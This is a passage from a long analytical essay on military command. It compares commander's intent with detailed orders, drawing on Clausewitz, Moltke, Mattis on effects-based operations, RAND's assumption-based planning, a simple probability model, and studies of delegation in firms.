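| **Captain doesn't know the purpose** | He waits at the landslide | He takes another road and then guards a ruined bridge |
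| **Captain knows the purpose** | He sees that the ridge track would work but has to ask first | He takes the ridge track and reports it |

In this sense Bungay is right almost by definition, because telling the captain why the reserve needs the bridge doesn't restrict his choice of route. But Bungay also claims that more alignment lets a leader grant more autonomy, which predicts that people who understand the purpose will do roughly what the issuer wants when they choose for themselves. He supports this by calling the combination of alignment and autonomy the hallmark of high-performing organisations since the Roman army, but he doesn't discuss any organisations that had both and failed.

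*A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* offers better evidence, from an experiment with a simulated law-enforcement task. Some intent statements told subordinates which specific actions the commander preferred, while others gave the values he would use to rank actions. The researchers measured agreement by correlating the subordinates' rankings of possible courses of action with the commander's. When the mission changed unexpectedly, the less prescriptive statements of values produced more agreement than the lists of preferred actions, as Bungay would expect. The finding comes from a simulation, and it doesn't show that statements of values work better when everything goes to plan.

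The ranking method also avoids a problem in Shattuck and Woods's study, which counted each response only as a match or a mismatch. Suppose the battalion commander ranks four options, and the captain swaps the top two but otherwise agrees. On the usual measure of rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 a complete reversal, their rankings score 0.8. If he instead swaps the best option with the worst, they score −0.8. Comparing only their first choices would count both cases as mismatches.

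Shattuck and Woods argue that general plans give subordinates more flexibility but make a coordinated response less likely. Agreement between a leader and his subordinates doesn't close this coordination gap. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, General Moshe Dayan gave Israeli brigade commanders a target, the Suez Canal, and 48 hours to reach it, and told them not to signal for more men or weapons. They had a clear aim and, in his words, "a huge measure of independence". On one occasion, a whole brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Dayan later concluded that the army's capacity for misadventure had been limitless. The commanders all knew their target, but nobody was in a position to tell the third brigade that the other two needed help.

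## Why do correctly executed actions fail, and what should the executor do then?

A captain can understand his order, do exactly what his commander wants and still get the wrong result. The enemy may react, a small difference may grow into a large one, or the plan may rest on a mistaken idea of what causes what. The captain can then carry on, change his method, change the task, stop, or refer the matter back to his commander. The right choice depends mainly on which of the plan's assumptions has failed, so he needs to know those assumptions.

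### Opponents who react

When the enemy avoids the bridge, crosses at a ford upstream and attacks the reserve from the side, the company's good work may have caused the failure. If the company had dug in badly, the enemy commander might have attacked the bridge.

Clausewitz thought war differed from the crafts and the arts because a commander acts on somebody who reacts, while a mechanic works on dead matter and an artist on minds that yield. Beyerchen (1992) builds a reading of *On War* on this point in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*. Beyerchen points to Clausewitz's comparison of war with a wrestling match. Wrestlers get into positions that neither could hold alone, so nobody could work out the match by studying each man separately. Beyerchen adds that war is unlike chess because an opponent who wants to win will often try to change the rules.

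### Small differences that grow

Beyerchen calls war nonlinear, a term from mathematics. In a linear system, output changes in proportion to input, and the whole equals the sum of its parts. If the defence of the bridge were linear, a second company of the same strength would double its effectiveness. But the second company might add much more than that by covering the ford, or it might weaken the defence by blocking the only road with its trucks.

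Some nonlinear systems, like the logistic map, are also extremely sensitive to how they start. Beyerchen illustrates this with an image from the end of Clausewitz's first chapter, which describes war as a mixture of violent passion, chance and policy. Clausewitz writes that a theory of war must keep its balance among them "like an object suspended between three magnets". A magnetic pendulum pulled aside and released over one magnet soon comes to rest. Over two magnets, it swings back and forth before it settles. Over three equal magnets, it follows a long, intricate path that nobody can make it repeat, because nobody can release it from exactly the same point twice.

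Beyerchen thinks Clausewitz may well have seen this demonstration, though he doesn't claim that Clausewitz anticipated chaos theory. The image is weak evidence on its own, since most readers take it to mean only that a theorist shouldn't overemphasise any one of the three forces. Beyerchen has better evidence in Clausewitz's statement that the very nature of interaction "is bound to make it unpredictable".

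Beyerchen explains what Clausewitz meant by chance using three ways the French mathematician Henri Poincaré said it arises. The first is the combined effect of very many small causes. If a few trucks in every hundred break down, a planner can calculate the average and bring spares. The second is a tiny cause that grows. A driver takes a wrong turning in the dark, the column follows him, and the company reaches the bridge after the enemy. A planner can't use an average to prepare for this, because nobody can tell beforehand which small mistake will matter. The third arises when people divide the world into separate pieces for convenience and two of the pieces affect each other. The captains who met on the ridge track were unlucky in this way, because somebody had planned their journeys separately even though both used the same road.

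The effects of an action can also compound. Clausewitz observed that a beaten army loses heart and then loses men and weapons in the retreat, which lowers its morale further. A defeat twice as large may therefore do far more than twice the harm. But he also allowed that a defeat may rouse forces in the losing country that would otherwise have stayed dormant, so the same well-executed attack could weaken one enemy's resistance and strengthen another's.

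### Did Clausewitz believe in planning?

Terence Holmes rejected Beyerchen's reading in a 2007 article, *Planning versus Chaos in Clausewitz's On War*. He argued that commentators had dwelt on the book's chaotic side and neglected planning, which he considered one of its dominant themes. On his account, Clausewitz means that a planner must try to predict the enemy's reactions and allow for them, not that those reactions are bound to wreck the plan. Friction makes the plan hard to carry out, and the military genius is above all the person who can carry it out despite friction.

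Clausewitz's writing offers good support for both Holmes and Beyerchen. Clausewitz told the crown prince to trust his earlier reflections over the vivid impressions of battle, which supports Holmes. Clausewitz's remark that interaction makes war unpredictable supports Beyerchen, and it is hard to read as advice to predict better. *War Is the Storm* (2022), an article in the U.S. Naval War College's journal, later supported Beyerchen's side by placing complexity at the core of Clausewitz's theory.

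Samuels tries to reconcile the two by comparing war to the weather. People can partly forecast a chaotic system, so Clausewitz could consistently regard war as chaotic and still value planning. Samuels also quotes the original version of the popular saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy. Moltke wrote that no plan "extends with certainty beyond the first encounter with the main hostile force", but added that the conduct of war had never degenerated into "blind arbitrariness".

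Samuels thinks Beyerchen overstated his case, but Beyerchen concedes much of the point. He says an observer can anticipate the general kind of pattern the pendulum will trace, though not its actual path. He also finds roughly proportional relationships in *On War*, such as the idea that an enemy will resist a small demand less than a large one. Watts sets a similar limit with another of Hayek's ideas, "pattern prediction", which covers the general features of an outcome but not the details.

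The remaining disagreement is more about what Clausewitz wanted to stress than about what a planner can know. A battalion commander can usefully mention the ford in his order, but not include a timetable for defending it.

### Effects-based operations

Every order that states a purpose contains a claim about causes. "Hold the bridge so the reserve can cross" implies that holding the bridge will allow the reserve to cross. *PLANS ARE PREDICTIONS*, an essay on Substack, treats a plan as a hypothesis about which actions will cause useful effects. If the hypothesis is false, the plan will fail even with good execution.

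American planners tried to make these claims explicit in an approach called effects-based operations. They began with a change they wanted in the enemy's behaviour rather than with targets to destroy, worked back to the actions that should cause it, and then measured whether the change had happened. They supported this with system-of-systems analysis, treating the enemy's leadership, forces, economy and society as connected networks and looking for the points where a strike would have the most effect.

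General James Mattis, a U.S. Marine, headed U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed concepts and training for all the services. In August 2008 he told his staff to immediately stop using, sponsoring or exporting the terms and concepts of effects-based operations. He explained why in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* (2008).

Mattis argues that the approach requires planners to know more about the enemy than anyone can find out, and that the enemy's courage, imagination and free will would upset their forecasts anyway. He also says it made headquarters demand too much information, moved decisions up to large staffs, and filled orders with jargon that subordinates and allies could not follow.

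His main example is Israel's war against Hezbollah in the summer of 2006. According to a U.S. Army study he cites, supporters of the approach in the Israeli forces believed that precise air attacks on critical systems could completely immobilise an enemy, and that Israel would therefore need few or no ground troops. This theory about the enemy was false. The doctrine also referred to creating a "cognitive perception of defeat" in the enemy, and the study suggested that such language left commanders with different ideas of what their superiors wanted. So an approach meant to close the effects gap also widened the alignment gap.

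Mattis accepts that the Israelis performed poorly for several reasons, so one war can't show how much the doctrine contributed. He also uses the air campaigns against Iraq in 1991, over Kosovo in 1999 and at the start of the Iraq war in 2003, which he considers inconclusive when air forces acted alone. These examples seem to be stronger evidence against fighting without ground troops than against planning from effects. He also supports his case with a sentence about "chance, uncertainty, and friction" that he attributes to Clausewitz, but his footnote cites a 2004 article by Justin Kelly and David Kilcullen. He calls these three a trinity, but the trinity in *On War* is passion, chance and policy, which Clausewitz compared to three magnets.

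Mattis accepted that the approach worked for what he called closed systems, such as power grids and railways, where planners can measure the results. An engineer can work out which substations to destroy to black out a city, but whether the blackout makes the government give in depends on people. Mattis also kept regular assessments of progress and the study of a society's history and politics. Otherwise he wanted mission-type orders, clear intent and constant feedback.

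Defenders replied that he had described a caricature. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) blamed the way people had applied the concept and maintained that the original principles neither required perfect intelligence nor discouraged initiative. A contributor to Small Wars Journal, an online military magazine, wanted the armed forces to keep what was valuable and fix the implementation.

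Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It* reported airmen's argument that an effects-based approach could have helped prevent the debacle in Iraq after 2003, because it would have made planners name the outcome they wanted and consider the resources it needed. The airmen said that General Tommy Franks had planned only for the main combat phase. They also said that young officers on the ground in Iraq and Afghanistan had adopted the approach and found it useful.

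The dispute was partly between services. In February 2009, Mattis told reserve officers that the United States would not win without many troops on the ground, which Air & Space Forces Magazine took as a dig at airmen. His order didn't end the effects-based approach. By 2013 the Air Force was preparing doctrine that again strongly favoured it, as the magazine reported in *The Assault on EBO*.

Mattis shares the airmen's best point, that planners should name the outcome first, since a statement of intent does the same. They disagree about how far along a chain of consequences anyone can calculate. Mattis seems right that long chains running through other people's decisions can't be calculated. But a commander who gives up the vocabulary of effects still has to predict them. When he orders a company to hold a bridge for the reserve, he is predicting that holding it will help the reserve, and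 he should tell the captain how to recognise that the prediction has failed.

### The executor's five choices

When the expected effect doesn't appear, the captain has to decide whether it is merely late or whether the problem is his method, the task, or the purpose.

| Choice | Condition | At the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | The plan's assumptions still hold, and the trouble is of a kind the issuer expected | The enemy shells the far bank |
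| Change the method | The method has failed, the task still serves the purpose, and another method lies within the boundaries | A landslide blocks the valley road, and the captain takes the ridge track |
| Change the task | The task is impossible or no longer serves the purpose, another task would, and there is no time to ask | The bridge is down, the radio is dead, and the captain secures a ford |
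| Stop | Nothing the executor can do serves the purpose, or carrying on does more harm than the result is worth | The reserve has already crossed elsewhere, and the company is losing men for nothing |
| Refer back | The purpose itself looks wrong, or the best action crosses a boundary or affects other units | The enemy is about to take the bridge, and only blowing it up would stop him |

Deciding whether to carry on or change something is difficult because effects take time. If the commander expects the enemy to pull back within two hours of seeing the company, the captain shouldn't worry after thirty minutes but should after three hours. If the order doesn't include the expected timing, a nervous captain will give up too early and a stubborn one too late.

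When the captain sees enemy troops moving upstream, he should report it, because the battalion commander would know whether another unit is already guarding the ford. He should also send a few men to look, since he can easily call them back. If he sends most of his company to the ford and the movement is a feint, he loses the bridge. He should be fairly sure what the enemy is doing before he makes a move he can't reverse.

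A captain who stops still has to get his men into a safe position and report that the bridge is no longer held. Stopping is also the easiest choice to abuse, because tired and frightened people readily conclude that nothing more can be done. Clausewitz's warning about subordinates who declare every difficulty insurmountable applies most to this choice.

Referring back takes time, but the captain can combine it with another choice by reporting what he will do unless the commander objects, as he did on the ridge track.

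Training and blame also influence which choice people make. Samuels warns that troops who have followed detailed orders and never learned to use initiative will probably wait for new orders when the plan fails, which lets the enemy decide what happens next. Samuels, citing Storr, argues that a commander who will suffer for a subordinate's well-intentioned mistake will keep close control and allow little initiative. Storr wants armies to support people openly after such mistakes. Samuels agrees, but doubts that this is always realistic in countries where the press and politicians expect somebody to resign.

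### How assumptions and warning signs help

The captain can more easily tell which condition applies if the order includes the assumptions behind it. RAND, an American research institute, developed a method called assumption-based planning for finding such assumptions. According to RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), organisations can often trace an unwelcome surprise to an assumption that their leaders didn't expect to fail or had forgotten they were making.

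The book, by James Dewar, sets out five steps. Planners first list their plan's assumptions. Next they pick out those that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan fails without them, and vulnerable, meaning some plausible event could break them. They then choose signposts, which are early signs that an assumption is failing. The last two steps are shaping actions, which help keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

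At the bridge, the assumption that the valley road is open is vulnerable but not load-bearing, because the company can use the ridge track. The assumption that nobody will be able to wade the river at the bridge is load-bearing but hardly vulnerable, since the river won't dry up by noon. The assumption that the enemy can reach the reserve only over the bridge is both. Boats or bridging equipment moving upstream would be a signpost. Laying mines at the ford would be a shaping action, and keeping one platoon beside its trucks would be a hedging action. The battalion commander needs only a few more lines in his order:

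> I am assuming that the enemy can reach the reserve only over this bridge. If you see boats or bridging equipment moving upstream, tell me at once. If you can't reach me, hold the bridge with two platoons and send the third to the ford.

These lines also combine the two readings of Clausewitz in practice. The commander has thought about how the enemy might respond, as Holmes would want, without claiming to know what the enemy will do.

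Dewar considers the method's niche relatively narrow. In a later chapter, *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, he describes it as a way to test and improve an existing plan. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, RAND says it developed the method mainly for the U.S. Army's medium- and long-term planning. Using it for an operation that lasts a morning therefore extends the original idea. The captain can't work through five steps under fire, so his commander has to work through them beforehand and pass on only the one or two assumptions that matter most.

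A good warning sign must be visible to the captain, appear early enough for him to act, and differ from ordinary trouble. "Heavy resistance" fails the last test, because a captain would expect resistance whether or not the plan was sound. Planners will also miss some assumptions, particularly where they have treated two connected things as separate. In the subtitle of his book, *A Tool for Reducing Avoidable Surprises*, Dewar claims only to reduce surprises, not to eliminate them.

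### What local adaptation can't repair

Local adaptation can correct a method or a task but, as with the worthless town beyond the river, not a mistaken purpose.

Watts's 2004 preface gives a large-scale example. Watts considers the American forces' performance in the main combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war exemplary. Yet more than a year later, it was far from clear that the United States would achieve its intended end state, a stable, prosperous and at least somewhat democratic Iraq. The theory that removing Saddam Hussein would lead to such a country with modest further effort was set far above the level of a company commander. A captain who found a faster road to Baghdad would have helped win the battle but could not have corrected the theory.

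A false theory is especially hard to notice when everybody shares it. Suppose five captains each have a 30 per cent chance of misjudging how the enemy will react. If they make their mistakes independently, all five will be wrong only about once in 400 times, and comparing their judgements will usually reveal the problem. If they all learned the same theory from the same manual, they will all be wrong 30 per cent of the time, and their agreement will reassure them. Israeli planners who believed that air attacks would paralyse Hezbollah could have switched targets every day without correcting that mistake, and they could have blamed each failure on not having hit enough targets yet.

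The best protection is to write down beforehand what result would count against the theory, and by when. For example, a planner could write that if enemy rocket fire hasn't fallen after a week of bombing, the bombing probably won't stop it. Defenders of effects-based operations can fairly claim that measuring effects was part of their approach, and Mattis kept regular assessments for much the same reason.

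Somebody with the authority to change the purpose must then act on the result. Clausewitz expected this in war, since he wrote that the political aim must adapt itself to its chosen means. An executor can help by reporting the problem to his superiors. If the captain reports that the company held the bridge and the reserve took the town, but the enemy kept fighting, he has given them evidence that they may have chosen the wrong town to attack, though they will learn from it only if they don't dismiss his report as an excuse.

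## When do detailed orders work better than intent?

Detailed orders work better than intent when the person giving them knows things about the method that are hard to pass on, or when the person carrying them out would choose badly without them. Both conditions are common. Even the Prussian army, where Bungay found his remedies, used detailed orders in August 1870, because Moltke knew where every corps was and the corps commanders did not.

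### Eight ways to command

Samuels asks three questions about any commander, one for each gap. Does he know more about the local situation than his subordinates? Does he want them to use their initiative or to follow orders? If things go wrong, does he intervene or let them react? Each question has two possible answers, so there are eight possible approaches.

| Approach | Who knows more | Subordinates should | Superior intervenes | Assessment |
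|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive Command | Subordinates | Use initiative | No | Fits trained and willing troops in unpredictable fighting |
| Enthusiastic Amateur | Subordinates | Use initiative | Yes | Dysfunctional |
| Restrictive Control | Subordinates | Follow orders | Yes | Fits raw or unwilling troops, for want of anything better |
| Detached Control | Subordinates | Follow orders | No | Dysfunctional |
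| Directive Control | Superior | Use initiative | Yes | Fits a commander who is at the decisive point in person |
| Umpiring | Superior | Use initiative | No | Dysfunctional |
| Logistic Control | Superior | Follow orders | Yes | Fits predictable operations that the superior sees better |
| Neglected Control | Superior | Follow orders | No | Dysfunctional |

Directive Command is more or less mission command. Samuels gives it another name partly to separate the theoretical idea from the doctrine that armies claim to follow.

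The bridge example illustrates the four dysfunctional approaches. Under Detached Control, the battalion commander prescribes the valley road without knowing about the landslide and leaves the captain to make the order work. Under Neglected Control, he sees the landslide on his screen but says nothing, perhaps because the captain's failure would suit him. An umpiring commander also sees it and says nothing, but only because he is sure the captain will manage. The Enthusiastic Amateur knows the captain is competent and better informed, but still calls every ten minutes with advice. Samuels suspects that modern Western armies may actually practise Detached Control, because they teach commanders staff procedures by rote, but he gives no evidence for this.

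The other four depend on circumstances. In Directive Control, commanders go forward to see for themselves. On 14 May 1940, when the German breakthrough in the Ardennes was most vulnerable, the corps commander Heinz Guderian visited his forward regiments, and his army group commander, Gerd von Rundstedt, visited him. Each had gone two levels down. Logistic Control gets its name because the superior moves units about like boxes of cargo. Samuels thinks the Soviet army of the 1980s may have aspired to it, since Marxist theory held that laws governed human affairs and that a commander who understood them could plan in detail.

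### Moltke's roads and Kitchener's volunteers

Samuels's best case for detail is a complicated manoeuvre during the Franco-Prussian War. In August 1870 Moltke bypassed two army commanders and wrote detailed orders directly to several corps. He knew the road network and where each formation was, and he realised that even able corps commanders would cause gridlock if they chose their own routes. The captains on the ridge track had the same problem on a smaller scale. Moltke could in principle have sent everyone all this information, but the corps commanders would then have had to agree on a plan among themselves, which takes longer than one person drawing up a timetable.

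Samuels takes the case from Bungay's book, so the main advocate of stating intent has recorded a clear exception to it. Nobody can prove that the corps would have jammed the roads without detailed orders, because Moltke gave them such orders. But the reasoning is sound, and it applies whenever many units share a few roads, radio frequencies or landing sites. A commander may also know more than his subordinates because he has kept his plans secret from them to preserve surprise before an attack.

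A commander's urge to give detailed orders is poor evidence that he knows enough to give good ones. On 16 August, at the climax of the battle of Mars-la-Tour, the French commander, Marshal Bazaine, was concentrating on where to put a single artillery battery. Samuels interprets this as a sign that Bazaine could not cope with the disaster around him. Moltke also bypassed his subordinates that month, but unlike Bazaine, he knew something that justified it.

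Lord Kitchener, the war minister, raised Britain's New Army divisions from volunteers at the start of the First World War, and they had almost no regular officers. In the 21st Division, every battalion commander and fourteen other regimental officers had come out of retirement, and the rest were newly commissioned. Senior commanders recognised that such troops could at first manage only the simplest manoeuvres, and only on detailed orders. Under this approach, called Restrictive Control, the commander gives detailed orders because he can't rely on his men to use what they know, even though they know the ground in front of them better than he does.

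In October 1914, a corps of German volunteers with only two months of training attacked at Langemarck in Belgium and could do little more than charge in a mass. Germany had the strongest tradition of delegation in Europe, but that didn't help recruits who had not learned the alternatives to a frontal charge. Troops can lack willingness as well as skill. In the autumn of 1918, exhausted German soldiers often just waited for the Allies to overrun them.

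An army that needs detailed orders also risks continuing to need them. Soldiers who only ever follow such orders don't learn to use initiative, which then justifies more detailed orders. Samuels adds that commanders may become so used to giving them that they don't notice when their subordinates have become reliable. The Somme fits this pattern to some extent. The corps commander at Thiepval doubted the ability of his reserve, yet the division that had just made the gains there was itself a New Army one.

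### How closing one gap widens another

If the battalion commander doesn't trust the captain, he can prescribe the route, the positions and the times. The captain will then do what his commander wants, which narrows the alignment gap. But he will keep doing it after the landslide or after the enemy has moved upstream, which widens the effects gap. If the commander tries to correct this from a distance, he has worse information than the captain and may make things worse. A very general order widens the alignment gap instead if the captain can't work out a suitable method.

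Samuels also thinks that troops used to detailed orders are easier to surprise, and he cites Storr's statistics on the effects of surprise. In frontal attacks, the attackers lose on average twice as many men as the defenders. An unexpected attack on the flank reverses the ratio, and one on the rear doubles the advantage again, making it eight times as effective as a frontal attack. If these figures are right, a defender has strong reasons to want captains who turn to face a threat without asking. But the figures don't show that captains under detailed orders suffer more surprises, because, at least as Samuels reports them, they don't separate armies by how they wrote their orders.

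An army's beliefs about war influence which mistake it makes. Commanders who think war is orderly expect to know more than their subordinates, so they aim for Logistic Control. When they actually know less, they slip into Restrictive Control without noticing. Commanders who think war is chaotic expect to know less, so they aim for Directive Command and may slip into Umpiring when they actually know more.

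### What the either/or questions hide

Samuels admits that the answers to his three questions should fall on a spectrum, and that his eight approaches are theoretical extremes. The question about knowledge has a deeper problem, because a commander can know more than his subordinate about one thing and less about another. The captain knows whether the ridge track will take a loaded truck, and the battalion commander knows that another column is coming the other way. If the commander orders the captain to stop, it is unclear whether he knows more or less about the local situation. He knows less about the ground, which makes him an Enthusiastic Amateur, but he is right to intervene.

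Samuels also uses "knowledge" in two senses. Restrictive Control applies when the commander knows less than his troops, but Samuels justifies it by the commander's "greater professional knowledge", meaning that the commander is the better soldier even if he knows less about the local situation. A typology with separate questions for information and skill would be clearer, though it would have sixteen approaches.

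He ranks the four usable approaches by how likely they are to reduce friction on one's own side and increase the enemy's. Directive Control comes first and Restrictive Control last, although he also concludes that none is inherently superior. Restrictive Control ranks last partly because commanders use it when they have poor information and untrained men, conditions in which almost any approach would do badly. In the same way, a hospital that takes all the worst accidents will have a high death rate even if its surgeons are good.

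The choice of cases has the same weakness. Samuels's examples of quick, flexible command are mostly German successes, while his example of slow, rigid command is a British failure on the Somme. In Task & Purpose's *4 Myths Of Mission Command Everyone Should Reconsider*, Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Warwick, disputes the usual picture of the two sides and says the German army of the Second World War often gave subordinates little freedom. In the French campaign of 1940, Erwin Rommel ignored his superior's intentions and took over from his own regimental commanders at the Meuse and at Arras. From his actions alone, an observer couldn't tell whether he understood the situation better than the men he replaced, which would make him a model of Directive Control, or didn't, which would make him an Enthusiastic Amateur.

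King also argues that the Allies gave initiative to a higher level of command. They supervised divisions closely and massed their artillery under armies and army groups, whose commanders had real freedom. This made their divisions less flexible. Near Caen in July 1944, a Canadian division stopped to wait for air and artillery support while the line in front of it was open, which amazed the German commander opposite. But King thinks the arrangement proved superior in campaigns that depended on concentrating very large forces. His article is short and gives no figures, so it can't settle which arrangement was better, but it does show that an army may use detailed orders at some levels and not at others.

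### Ten steps in a row

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has to complete ten independent steps, and one failure ruins the whole task. The order prescribes a method for each step, and the method works if the assumption behind it holds. Each assumption holds with probability *p*. An executor who chooses his own method succeeds at each step with probability *s* = 0.92, whether or not the assumption holds.

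If every assumption is 95 per cent reliable, strict obedience succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, and free choice with probability 0.92¹⁰, or 0.43. If the assumptions are only 85 per cent reliable, obedience falls to 0.20, while free choice stays at 0.43. The two methods are equally good when *p* equals *s*, so even an imperfect plan beats improvisation if it is right more often than the executor.

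The executor can also follow the order until he sees an assumption fail and only then choose his own method. Suppose he notices a failed assumption with probability *d* = 0.8, and wrongly thinks that a sound one has failed with probability *f* = 0.05. Each step then succeeds with probability

*p*[(1 − *f*) + *fs*] + (1 − *p*)*ds*

The first part covers sound assumptions, where the executor usually follows the order and succeeds but sometimes raises a false alarm and has to rely on his own method. The second part covers failed assumptions, which he must notice and then work around. At *p* = 0.95, the formula gives 0.983 for each step and 0.84 for all ten.

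| What the executor does | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the order whatever happens | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Chooses his own method at every step | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Departs only on seeing an assumption fail, *f* = 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Departs only on seeing an assumption fail, *f* = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Following the order with permission to depart from it does much better than both extremes if false alarms are rare. If the executor doubts half of the sound assumptions, he does slightly worse than strict obedience at *p* = 0.95. Moltke seems to have had a similar rule in mind when he warned that it is "always a serious matter" to abandon a settled plan for an unprepared one without pressing need.

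The formula also shows when permission to depart from the plan helps. Compared with an executor who always obeys, one who may depart rescues a share (1 − *p*)*ds* of the steps and spoils a share *pf*(1 − *s*) that would have gone well. At *p* = 0.95, permission helps as long as *f* stays below about 0.48. At *p* = 0.85, it helps even if the executor doubts every assumption, because the plan is wrong so often.

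These thresholds depend heavily on the executor's skill. If he is a New Army officer whose own methods work only 60 per cent of the time, then at *p* = 0.95 he does better than strict obedience only if his false-alarm rate *f* is below about 0.06. If he is nervous and raises a false alarm three times in ten, he completes all ten steps with probability 0.22, against 0.60 for obedience. Even at *p* = 0.85 he does worse, 0.14 against 0.20. On these numbers the senior commanders of 1915 were right to insist on detailed orders, although the plans were sometimes bad.

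Lowering *s* can also represent traffic. Suppose the captain is skilled, but half of his otherwise successful departures block another column, and a blocked column counts as a failure. Then *s* falls to 0.46. With few false alarms and *p* = 0.95, he succeeds with probability 0.55, which is again lower than if he obeyed. Moltke's corps commanders in 1870 were highly competent but would still have had a low *s*, because what each did depended on the others.

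The calculation is crude. It treats steps as independent, but ten assumptions that rest on the same map may all hold or fail together. In that case obedience succeeds 95 per cent of the time instead of 60, and there is much less reason to allow departures. The calculation also ignores that executors can often recover from a failed step, which helps all the methods. Nobody can measure *d* and *f* before a battle, but an issuer can affect them, since a captain who knows the plan's assumptions and warning signs should notice more failures and raise fewer false alarms.

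### Too much freedom in 1956

Lythgoe (2020), a U.S. Army officer who taught at the Army's staff college, uses military history in *Beyond Auftragstaktik* to argue against colleagues who want to push every decision as far down as possible. He thinks that beyond a certain point, more freedom makes a force less effective, and that a completely decentralised force is a mob.

Lythgoe's main evidence comes from Israel. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, some of Moshe Dayan's brigades did well on their own and others didn't, and Israeli units often fired on their own side. Afterwards, commanders decided that they had given the brigades too much independence. In the Six-Day War of 1967, division commanders made sure that their brigades supported each other, and the next level of command coordinated the divisions. Lythgoe calls the results "nothing short of spectacular".

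The comparison over eleven years isn't a clean test of command methods, because in 1967 the Israeli air force also destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground on the first morning, which would have helped under any system. Comparing two divisions in the same campaign is more useful. Israel Tal's division drove along the Mediterranean coast towards El Arish, where faulty intelligence and unexpected events forced a series of improvisations that barely resembled his plan. Ariel Sharon's division carried out a tightly controlled attack on a fortified Egyptian position at Umm-Qatef. Both succeeded. A fortified position stays where it is, so a planner can scout it and assign each unit its part. In the terms of the ten-step illustration, Sharon probably had a higher *p* than Tal. The two cases fit the rule that detailed orders work better when *p* is high, though they can't prove it.

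Lythgoe also challenges the story of German success through improvisation. Guderian's corps planned and rehearsed its crossing of the Meuse at Sedan long before May 1940. Its orders were detailed, and the 1st Panzer Division's included a table coordinating supporting fire. Only the centre of the three crossings went well. Friedrich Kirchner, who commanded the 1st Panzer Division there, pushed on during the night without orders, as he knew Guderian would want. This left his infantry without tanks in a narrow bulge, with French tanks gathering to attack. Guderian, who was forward with the division, hurried back to the crossing and had tanks sent over the river. They reached a key ridge just before the French did.

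Kirchner's initiative made the gain, but holding it took central coordination. Within three days the same corps used a detailed order, a subordinate's bold departure from it, and direct intervention from above. In Samuels's scheme, that combination would require at least two different approaches. Lythgoe mentions that initiative could do little at Kursk in 1943, because the Soviet defence was so well prepared that the German commanders attacking it had no good method to choose.

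Lythgoe doubts that shared intent can coordinate units for long. A commander and his subordinates agree on intent while picturing a certain future, and as the battle departs from that picture, their understandings diverge. He thinks intent, like a detailed plan, has a "short half-life in combat". He doesn't measure how quickly this happens, but the captains in Shattuck and Woods's experiment disagreed with their superiors as soon as a surprise arrived, so it can happen quickly.

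He also proposes that commanders adjust control in a repeating cycle. He rejects the standard advice to balance control and freedom, because a commander who chooses one setting at the start will soon have the wrong one. In each round, the commander imposes the least control that will keep units supporting each other, tells subordinates his intent, lets them act, and uses their reports to decide how much control the next round needs. The least control needed can still be a lot, as in an air assault or an attack through a minefield. The commander can't loosen control safely unless he knows where his units are, so he needs their reports, even though many junior officers see reporting as micromanagement.

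The cycle seems the most sensible advice in the literature on this question, though Lythgoe does not test it, and Guderian, who managed something like it, could see events from the riverbank. King describes a related method that American and British forces use, in which staffs work out the decisions a commander may face and rehearse them beforehand. A captain who has rehearsed what to do if the bridge is down can act freely within limits his superior has already checked.

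### Firms in the Great Recession

Economists have better data on delegation than soldiers do, because they can survey thousands of firms. In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) asked whether delegation helped companies during the recession that began in the late 2000s. Delegation might help because turbulence makes local managers' knowledge more valuable and headquarters' plans go out of date faster. But bad times also call for painful decisions, and a plant manager is unlikely to recommend closing his own plant.

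They used two large datasets, one covering firms in ten developed countries and the other official data on American business sites. Both record how much power headquarters had given to plant managers before the crisis, so the crisis can't have caused the differences in delegation. The researchers compared firms across industries, judging how hard the recession hit each industry by what happened to its exports and how durable its products were. Durable goods suffer more in a recession because people can put off buying a car more easily than buying food. In the hardest-hit sectors, firms that had delegated more did better than centralised ones.

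The pattern held when the researchers instead measured turbulence by how fast products came and went or how much share prices fluctuated. It also held after they considered two rival explanations, that managers feared bankruptcy and that coordination had become easier or harder. Aghion and colleagues' finding is about the average firm in bad times, and they still warn that decentralisation "will be suboptimal in many environments".

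This matches the ten-step illustration, in which freedom becomes more valuable as a plan's assumptions become less reliable. It is also stronger evidence than any of the battles, because it covers many firms, includes those that failed to benefit, and has a comparison group. But the firms were not randomly assigned to delegate, so those that did may have had better managers, who might have done well in a recession anyway. Delegating power also differs from stating intent, since a plant manager may be free to decide on hiring and investment without knowing what headquarters wants. The study is therefore better evidence for giving subordinates freedom than for telling them the purpose of an order.

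### Trust, and who pays for mistakes

Whether leaders delegate also depends on how much they trust people. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, studied who decides about investment, hiring, production and sales in almost 4,000 firms in the United States, Europe and Asia. Firms with headquarters in regions where people trust each other more were significantly more likely to leave these decisions to plant managers. The researchers also looked within multinational firms, to separate the effect of trust from other differences between companies. So some firms probably keep control because their headquarters are in a region with less trust, rather than because detailed instructions suit their work.

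Samuels thinks that a commander with unreliable subordinates may do better to fall back on detailed orders, but Lythgoe holds that extra controls can't make up for missing trust. He argues that if war is chaotic, an army needs some freedom to win, and that tightening control because of doubts about one's own side ignores the enemy. He seems right about an army that has years to train. But a general who has to attack next week with the 21st Division can't train new battalion commanders first, and by the numbers in the ten-step illustration, detailed orders would nearly triple his chances.

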